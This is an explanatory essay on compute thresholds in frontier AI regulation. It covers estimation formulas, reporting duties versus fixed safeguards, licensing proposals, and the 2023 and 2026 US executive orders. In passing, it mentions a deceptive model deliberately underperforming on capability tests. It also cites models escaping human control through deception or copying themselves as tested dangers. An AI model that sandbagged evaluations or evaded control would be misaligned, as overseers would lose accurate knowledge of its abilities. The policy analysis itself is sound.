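# Compute Thresholds in Frontier AI Law: Reporting Duties or Fixed Safety Measures

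## What a compute threshold is and what duties it can trigger

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law treats an AI model, or the company that built it, differently. It counts the arithmetic operations a developer uses in training, the stage in which a model acquires its abilities from data. Since 2023, governments have used such thresholds to single out frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and exclude the far larger number of smaller models. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The usual American threshold is 10^26, ten times higher.

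Legislators worry about harm, for example a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but a compute threshold measures only the amount of calculation used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) connect the two by reasoning that more training compute tends to mean fewer errors on the training task, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. These relationships are all loose, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute is still a practical measure. A developer can calculate it early and at little expense, and cannot easily lower it without ending up with a worse model. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets.

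### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, not the speed at which chips perform them. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at full speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

For language models there is a handy estimate. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the standard formula:

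C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, explains that the six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, adding four more.

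Take the largest of the Llama 3 models, which Meta released in July 2024. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That matches the figure Meta published. It puts the model above the European threshold and below the usual American one. Doing that much computation in a week would take about 200,000 A100 chips running at full speed, which helps explain why only rich companies cross these thresholds.

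The formula needs an adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data that estimates compute for a range of open models, follows the usual practice of counting only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, is therefore treated as a 50-billion-parameter model.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware. The European Commission's formula is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is their peak speed, and U is the share of that peak they achieved. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Developers may use either method, provided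 that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent. An error of that size would not move Llama 3 across either threshold.

It is harder to decide which computation to count. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024 they estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent as much computation, and they thought it impractical to re-measure a model after every adjustment. But California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission also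 counts computation used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities the developer passes on to a smaller one.

These choices matter more than they used to. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the EU's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model in the stages after pre-training.

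Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute much less precisely than its developer can. When a company publishes the details, Epoch AI's estimates should be right to within a factor of three. When it publishes almost nothing, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, the margin is a factor of about 31 in each direction. An estimate of 3 × 10^25 with that margin runs from about 10^24 to about 9 × 10^26, so the model could fall below both thresholds, between them or above both. In practice, a law with a compute threshold relies on the developer's own figure.

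### The trigger and the consequence

Every law of this kind has a trigger, which determines which models or developers it covers, and a consequence, which determines what they must do. Heim and Koessler break these two parts into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, at what value of the metric the rule begins, and which requirements apply above that value. The first four questions define the trigger.

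A law's compute threshold and the duty it triggers can vary independently. A threshold of 10^26 operations could require a company to notify the government in writing, or it could forbid the company to train the model at all. The criticism that 10^26 is an arbitrary number is therefore separate from the criticism that the required safeguards are useless, and fixing one problem would not fix the other.

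Consequences run roughly from light to heavy:

1. Notify. The developer tells a government body that a model has crossed the line or is going to. Under the AI Act it has two weeks at most, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
2. Publish. The developer puts documents before the public. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It also sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents.
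3. Evaluate. The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, often by having people try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. The law demands an answer to the question "what can this model do?" and may stop there.
4. Admit outside evaluators. People independent of the developer test the model or inspect the company's safety practices. Now the developer no longer controls every question or every result.
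5. Secure the model weights. The weights are the values the parameters end up with after training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Security means restricting staff access, hardening the data centre and so on, and it costs money whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous.
6. Apply named safeguards. The law itself picks the measure. It might require, for instance, that every model above the line carry a filter against requests for help with pathogens.
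7. Limit development or release. The law caps the size of training runs, holds back a launch until the developer meets some condition, or takes a model off the market.

Notifying and publishing are reporting duties, which require the developer to disclose information but let it choose its own safeguards. Evaluations and outside access are forms of scrutiny. Security requirements, named measures and limits on release become fixed safeguards when the law imposes them on every model above the threshold, regardless of evaluation results. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but this requires a decision about that particular model, not just evidence that it crossed 10^25 operations.

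The order is only approximate. A legal duty to protect model weights may add almost no cost for a company that already guards them well, while a long outside evaluation just before a launch may be very expensive. Some duties also fall between the steps. The AI Act requires developers of models above its compute threshold to "assess and mitigate" certain risks, but does not specify in advance what they must do. A disclosure duty can also lead a company to do more than the duty literally requires. Heim and Koessler point out that a firm that must report its security measures has a strong reason to have some, since an empty report looks irresponsible.

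### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Compute is one of three things a legislator could measure. Another is capability. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which further duties or safeguards apply. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Capability thresholds are the most common kind in safety frameworks, which are developers' written policies on what they test for and how they will respond to the results.

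A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, combining likelihood and severity, above which an activity is unacceptable. Older industries have had these thresholds for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An equivalent for AI might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

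The closer a measure comes to actual harm, the later and less reliably anyone can know it.

Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins and measure it when the run ends. Large runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully, and Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer typically knows it will cross a compute threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They add that the information a developer can provide then may be of little use for judging risk, since the model does not exist yet.

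A model's capabilities can be tested only once training has begun, and they can keep improving after it ends. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other later improvements can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Tests run before those improvements can therefore understate the capabilities users will eventually get. Showing that a model can do something is also much easier than showing that it cannot. Slightly rewording a question may change the result, and a developer or a deceptive model might deliberately lower the model's performance.

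Risk depends on all of that and on facts outside the model, such as who will use it, how many people want to do harm with it, and how good society's defences are. Aviation regulators can calculate risk from a long record of failures, but estimates for AI rest mostly on risk models and expert judgement, and may miss whole scenarios. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the ideal basis for decisions in theory but too unreliable to settle them in practice. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

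### When the trigger errs

Any trigger will sometimes catch a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold may flood evaluators with large models that have only benign abilities and may exclude smaller models with harmful ones. The California Legislature acknowledged the second problem in SB 53 (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

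A fixed threshold tends to get worse in both respects over time. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, so more and more models cross it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend, it projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Many of those will be ordinary by the standards of their time. Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that the 10^25 threshold already covered older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

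Meanwhile, algorithmic efficiency is rising, so developers need less computation to get the same ability. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain advanced AI, collects estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or about seven months at the fastest. Developers can also use computation later, while the model is answering questions, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that would ordinarily take 10^26 operations in training but might need only 10^24 if the model used enough computation when answering. The threshold rules he surveys, including the AI Act's, do not count the computation used in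 answering.

How much do these errors matter? It depends on the consequence. Suppose H harmless models sit above the line and the duty costs each of them b. Suppose D dangerous models sit below it, and the duty would have given the public protection worth p from each. Then:

cost of errors = H × b + D × p

A heavier duty raises both b and p. If the law requires only a notice, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, and the government misses information about a dangerous model below it, which it might still get by asking. If the law requires strict safeguards, the harmless model may reach users late, in a weaker form, or never, and the dangerous model lacks the protections the legislature thought such models should have, unless another rule requires them.

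Heavier duties can also increase D, because they give developers more reason to stay just under the threshold. The AI company Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* raises this concern about developers gaming the threshold. Raising the threshold exempts more of the harmless models but also more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it covers more of both.

Heavier duties may still be justified, because they also do more good when the model covered is dangerous. If its developer only has to file a report, the model remains as dangerous as before. Legislators can also correct for the threshold's errors by letting developers argue that a large model is harmless, letting a regulator designate a small model as dangerous, or having someone revise the number as the technology changes.

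The laws and bills of 2023 to 2026 differ on whether crossing a compute threshold should bring only a duty to report and submit to examination, or fixed safeguards as well. A comparison has to cover what triggers the duty in each, what the duty requires, who decides which safeguards suffice, and what happens to a model that the threshold wrongly includes or excludes.

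## The proposal to use compute only to select models for scrutiny

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for attaching only light consequences to crossing a compute threshold. In their scheme, a developer that crosses one has to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks. The results, not the amount of compute, then determine which safeguards the model needs. Their argument depends on what compute can and cannot measure, so they start with what a regulator needs from any metric.

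### How compute scores against its rivals

Heim and Koessler want a metric to track risk and to share the practical advantages of compute: it should be easy to measure, hard to game, known early and open to outside checks. Early knowledge matters because a developer can then tighten its security before there is a model to steal. They also want the metric to rise with the developer's resources, which keeps small organisations out. At 2024 prices, they put the chip time for a run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and for a run of 10^25 at about $7 million. A company that can spend that much can afford to run some tests, and a university laboratory will rarely come near the threshold.

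They grade eleven metrics on these properties, including the following seven:

| Metric | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to game | Known before training | Outsiders can check | Tracks cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | High | Medium to high |
| Loss (prediction error) | Medium to high | Medium to high | High | No | Medium | Medium to high |
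| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods by estimating how much computation older methods would have needed to reach the same performance. Using it could account for rising algorithmic efficiency, but researchers have not agreed on which performance test to base it on, and a company might have to reveal a good deal about its methods before anyone could check the figure. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

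The grades are the authors' own first-pass judgements, and their text is sometimes more negative than their table. For example, they call measuring capabilities "very challenging" but grade its ease as medium. Even so, the pattern is informative. Compute gets only a medium for tracking risk, which they consider the most important property, and several alternatives score higher. Its advantages are administrative, which makes it useful for deciding which models to examine but poorly suited to deciding what to do about them.

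Heim and Koessler argue that crude proxies should trigger duties that are "less costly and less definitive", while better proxies can trigger expensive and final ones. Stricter duties also call for a higher threshold, so that they cover fewer harmless models. A legislature that follows this rule would use compute first, as an inexpensive filter, and then capability tests for the much smaller group of models that remain. The duty to notify gives the regulator advance notice of new models, and the duty to evaluate makes companies spend money on understanding their own models.

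Other regulators already use thresholds to select cases for closer assessment, although the thresholds alone can't determine the right remedy. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a thorough study only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess its systemic risks.

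Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules not to depend on compute. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends largely on how an employer uses it, and small models can infringe copyright just as large ones can.

They wrote partly in reply to Hooker, who argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. They accept much of this argument but think it overlooks the threshold's purpose, which is to select models for scrutiny. A filter used this way can have an error rate that would be unacceptable in a final decision. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if it weakens at all, which would give regulators time to adjust.

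That expectation is the weakest part of the argument because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, pre-training already matters less relative to other uses of compute than it did. A developer can get around the threshold by training a model with less compute and using more when it answers, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, presents this as less of a concern. It estimates that a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of ten needs roughly 25 times as much computation when the model answers. It also reports that models with more training compute scored higher when the same amount of computation was spent on answers.

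### Three thresholds with different jobs

Koessler and colleagues fit the filter into a larger division of labour:

| Threshold | Job in regulation |
|---|---|
| Compute | First filter for scrutiny, oversight and precautionary measures such as security |
| Capability | Main trigger for further safeguards, including fast responses such as a pause |
| Risk | Ideal but immature basis for deciding on further safeguards, either directly or by helping to set capability thresholds |

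Risk managers use the term "risk acceptance criterion" for a condition under which an organisation may go ahead with something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues say that capability and risk thresholds can serve as such criteria, but compute thresholds should not. Whether a developer stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations or went on to 2 × 10^26 should not determine whether its model is judged fit for release.

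The other two thresholds could work together. A regulator would decide how large an increase in the chance of a biological attack the public should tolerate. Analysts would map the routes from a model's abilities to such an attack and look for the level of biological skill at which the estimated increase passes that limit. That level would become the capability threshold, and a developer whose model reached it would have to add safeguards that bring the estimate back within the limit.

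As of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, but no regulator had used one. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. A limit fixed in advance also stops a company from deciding, once it has paid for a model, that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable, though they admit it gives the company a reason to estimate that risk as low.

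*From Principles to Rules* (2024), which also discusses using a compute threshold to trigger risk assessments, concedes that it is unclear what regulators should require of frontier developers. A legislature that does not know which safeguards work has good reason not to write them into a statute. But the same uncertainty also weakens the case for using compute only as a filter, because if nobody has worked out what should follow a bad test result, the scrutiny produces only paperwork.

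### The exception for security

Both papers allow an exception for precautionary measures, and security is their main example. Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger "a few key precautionary mitigation measures", provided the developer can drop them once it shows they are unnecessary.

The reason is that nobody can fully evaluate a model until it exists, and once it exists somebody can steal it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as aviation regulators approve aircraft, explains that the weights amount to a single computer file. Training can take months, and developers commonly save partial copies along the way, so the risk of theft begins well before the final tests. If those tests show that the model can help build a weapon, the company can add a filter to its own product within days, but it cannot recall a copy that has already been stolen.

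According to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company had reached the third of five security levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at the third level can "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and the top levels are meant to withstand attacks by states.

Strong security only partly meets Heim and Koessler's own rule that crude proxies should trigger duties that are cheap and reversible. It is expensive, but a company can undo it if the model turns out to be harmless, having wasted some money. If a poorly guarded model turns out to be dangerous, the loss may be permanent.

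The limits of the exception are unclear, since theft is only one thing that can go wrong before testing is over. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, note that companies use models internally and give them to paid testers before release, and may never intend to release some models widely. If a precaution qualifies because harm could occur before the evaluation, then limits on internal use should qualify too. Heim and Koessler do not give a complete list of qualifying precautions, and a legislature could widen the exception until little of the rule remained.

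They make a second exception for very high thresholds that affect only a few rich companies. Heim has supported identity checks on the customers of large cloud providers on this basis. A fixed threshold for models would not qualify for this exception for long, since more models cross it every year.

### The legal version of the argument

Pistillo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article published by the Institute for Law and AI. They call a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Their additions mostly concern how such a rule would work as law.

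An evaluation can be a good basis for deciding what to do about a model but a bad way to define which models a law covers. A company needs to know whether a statute applies to it before it acts. If the statute covers models with dangerous capabilities, the company may find out only after it has paid for the training. Two competent evaluators may then disagree, and a small difference between their results could decide whether the company has legal duties. If the statute uses a compute threshold, the company can plan ahead and a regulator can check the amount of compute afterwards, for instance against the chip-hours cloud providers already bill for.

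Pistillo and colleagues also insist on a way to update the threshold. In the United States, Congress could let an agency change it first and take public comments afterwards. Congress could also set a date for review. They cite a study that found federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest that, under existing negligence law, training compute could count as evidence of whether a developer could have foreseen a harm. A company that trains an unusually large model might struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to have dangerous abilities or to attract sophisticated thieves. If courts do treat compute this way, a law that requires only reports could still push developers towards better safeguards, because the reports might later help someone sue them.

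### The case for attaching safeguards to the line

The opposing argument starts with the weakness of testing. Belfield calls it "untenable" to discover a model's abilities only after training when the model could cause serious harm or be stolen. Abilities can also appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Testing only the smaller versions would have given little reason to expect that jump.

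*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes ways to pause advanced AI development, concludes that evaluations cannot be the main trigger for a pause because some risks are unknown and evaluators cannot test for them. The paper would therefore use compute as the trigger and evaluations to adjust the threshold over time. Heim and Koessler would instead use compute to select models and evaluations to decide what happens to them.

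Licensing is the best-known way to put this into law. Anderljung and colleagues observe that a licence lets a regulator act beforehand, whereas fines come after the fact. A licence to deploy would resemble the approval of a new drug. They think this may be insufficient for models that could cause large-scale harm, because such models could be stolen or used internally, so they suggest a licence to develop as well. A developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. There are precedents for regulating research itself. American law requires a special certificate for experimental aircraft, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens have to register, follow handling rules and accept inspections.

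Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, as saying "I think we need a licensing regime". He wanted the government to be able to demand security guarantees before companies deploy tools above a certain size and capability. Anderljung and colleagues are more cautious: they would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, and they warned that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

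*Certified Safe* works the idea out in detail:

1. A developer that plans a training run above a large compute threshold applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timeline and estimates how capabilities will develop. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures before training starts.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up requirements for legal release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
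3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its use and the safeguards that must continue after release.

In this scheme, compute alone triggers the requirements for permission and verified security, but the conditions for release depend on the particular model. The proposal includes a caveat that a compute threshold may do a poor job of filtering out safe models, and a call for research on better filters.

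Belfield expects existing duties to grow in a similar direction. A duty to give notice before a large training run could become a duty to assess its risks, and eventually to apply for approval. Security reporting could become mandatory security standards, and regulators could use shared test results to decide whether to permit a model's release. He suggests that governments could enforce these requirements by letting only compliant companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

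American politicians have suggested versions of this too. Pistillo and colleagues describe the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, under which developers of lower-compute models would register them and run benchmarks. Developers of higher-compute models would submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King combined a compute threshold with notice, evaluation and a licence before deployment.

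The best argument for a licence may be that the company has to wait if the regulator does nothing. Under a reporting law, the company can release the model even if an understaffed office leaves a worrying report unread. Drug regulation shows how much this default matters. After a contaminated medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety, but the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962, after another drug disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days.

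### How bright the line is

Supporters of requiring safeguards at a compute threshold also say that the threshold is easy to enforce. A compute figure is in principle much easier to check than a claim about what a model can do. In practice, regulators depend on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it examined has an independent technical way to verify them. A regulator may not even know that a training run took place. Reporting laws have the same problem, but a company has more reason to understate its compute when the true figure would delay a launch for months. Pistillo and colleagues warn about creative accounting and about companies outsourcing part of the work.

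People who favour strict limits also disagree on where to set them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how governments might enforce international AI agreements, compares four proposals that give numbers. One would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, another above 10^25, and the other two above 10^27, a thousand times the lowest limit. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would be illegal under the first two. Three of the four proposals would also require licences or monitoring at a lower level, which ranges from 10^22 to 10^25.

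Some arbitrariness is unavoidable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a threshold imposes a sharp cutoff, while most risks vary continuously. A model just above the line is hardly more dangerous than one just below it. The government therefore needs a much better justification for a threshold that determines whether a developer may release its model than for one that triggers a reporting duty.

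### What the disagreement depends on

The two camps are closer than they look. Markus Anderljung co-wrote both the paper that discusses licences and the one that treats compute as a filter, and *Certified Safe* relies on experiments to decide which models a company may release. The camps differ mainly on what a developer may do while the evidence is missing. A developer that only has to notify and evaluate can normally go ahead until somebody finds a problem, while one that needs a licence has to wait until the regulator is satisfied.

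The better default depends on how much damage a model could do before testing is finished. If theft is the only serious danger in that period, a security requirement addresses it, and Heim and Koessler already allow one. If the company's own use of the model is also dangerous, the case for requiring permission before training is much stronger, because a test before public release comes too late.

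The case for the proposal also depends on whether any safeguards are worth having for every large model. Security is plausibly one, because it protects the weights whatever the model can do. Most others address a particular ability. A filter against requests for help with pathogens does little good on a model with no biological skill, and it does nothing to stop a model from helping people break into computers. This weakens the argument that safeguards should be fixed because tests miss abilities, since a legislature that picks the safeguards in advance has to guess at those same abilities with less information than the evaluators have. A licence avoids some of the guessing by setting conditions for each model, but those conditions rely on the tests again.

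Fixed safeguards are one answer to the reasonable fear that a regulator will collect reports and never act, but a legislature could instead give the regulator power to stop a particular model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering such a power in September 2026, along with a duty of care for AI companies. The power is useless if nobody in the agency can interpret the reports, but a lack of expertise would also damage a licensing system, perhaps more visibly. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator without enough expertise is at greater risk of capture by the industry it oversees. A licence from a captured regulator could make an unsafe model look safe.

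Finally, *The Closing Window* argues that limits on training are effective only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading a training run across many small clusters. Some specialised models already cast doubt on the second. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it found tens of thousands in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

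Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working or if algorithms improved significantly. Heim and Koessler's proposal also depends on a relationship between compute and danger, but that relationship can be weaker. Using compute as a filter is worthwhile if large models are more likely than small ones to be dangerous, whereas a government that delays every model above the same threshold has to show that enough of them are dangerous to justify the delay.

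## Two US executive orders: reporting by compute in 2023, testing by capability in 2026

Two American presidents have dealt with frontier models by executive order, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress and that the next president can cancel. Under Joe Biden's order of October 2023, compute thresholds determined which companies had to report to the government. Under Donald Trump's order of June 2026, tests of hacking ability determine which models the government would like to examine before release. Neither order requires a developer to add a safeguard, even if the results are alarming.

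### Who had to report under the 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 is one of the purest examples of a reporting duty. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by both size and danger. Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and it performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The order's examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from accessing those abilities.

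A company can't easily tell how dangerous a model will be before building it. The order therefore told the Commerce Department to translate the definition into technical conditions and to update them regularly. Until the department did so, these thresholds applied:

- 10^26 operations for any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes and proteins
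- for computing clusters, a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, in machines that share one data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second

The cluster threshold fits the first model threshold fairly well. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At half its peak speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. The government would thus learn about the few sites where a company could train a covered model in a reasonable time, even if the developer did not own the chips.

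The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower than the general one. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, that much compute would cost roughly $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. The order therefore gave up one of the main attractions of compute thresholds, that they spare small organisations, in order to reach models whose subject matter is much closer to a particular harm. It is an early example of a government adjusting a compute threshold according to what a model learns.

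### What they had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing a covered model or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one, so it could begin before training. They had to keep the government informed about:

1. their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
2. who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
3. the results of red-team tests, in which people try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour, along with any measures the company had taken in response

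The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, had 270 days to write guidance on red-team testing. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Read literally, this interim duty required companies to report results but not to run tests, so a company that had run none had nothing to report.

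Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The provisional threshold for these models was also 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size given above.

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law, so Biden had to rely on existing presidential powers. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president authority over industry for national defence, to require reports from developers and cluster owners. He used emergency economic powers for the cloud rules. Requiring information is a fairly modest use of such authority, and an order telling private companies how to build their models would probably have been harder to defend in court.

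In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. Companies would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months, and then answer its questions about the run. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

### What a bad test result would have changed

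If a developer's testers had found in 2024 that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would have had to tell the government and describe anything it had done in response. It could have reported that it had done nothing. The reporting provisions did not require the developer to fix the model or delay its release, and they did not give the Commerce Department the power to order either step.

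The reports might still have been useful, because officials could have called the company or warned the likely targets of an attack. The order also directed the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models for nuclear, chemical and biological threats, which would have helped officials judge what companies told them. But the reports went to the government, not the public, so a company with poor safeguards risked embarrassment only in front of officials. That weakens Heim and Koessler's point that having to report its security measures gives a firm a strong reason to have some.

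Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations, came out the following month. Companies may still have had runs to report before the revocation, since the duty also covered planned training. State legislators, notably in California, kept the 10^26 threshold in their own bills.

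### How the 2026 order picks out a model

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", contains no compute threshold. Section 3 of the text, published as *Executive Order 14409* in the Federal Register (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Several agencies develop classified benchmarks (standard tests) of how good AI models are at advanced cyber operations.
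2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and the defence of government networks, consults other officials and determines the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
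5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to the trusted partners, so the public could get the model considerably later. News reports often describe the period instead as a review just before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

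The 2026 benchmarks measure only cyber ability, so under the order's text a model that excelled at virology but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 2023 order had both a special threshold for biological models and a reporting duty on biological weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees this change as part of a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

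Every step for developers is voluntary. Section 3 of the order cannot be read to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Even if the tests show that a model is highly capable at hacking, the order gives the government no power to delay its release or demand changes. The Congressional Research Service also notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

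The government can still use other laws. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two cases. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. In late June, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the outlet that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in a model.

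She has a point, because a company deciding whether to volunteer a model in July 2026 had just watched the government force a competitor's products off the market. But this kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a legal power to block, since no statute defines what a company must show to get its model back on the market. Five Democratic senators complained to the White House about the shifting instructions and asked for the standards it used to evaluate models.

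### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and officials said on 3 August that they had met the deadline. They would not disclose the framework's contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, the White House reviewed the framework with a larger group of companies, which agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

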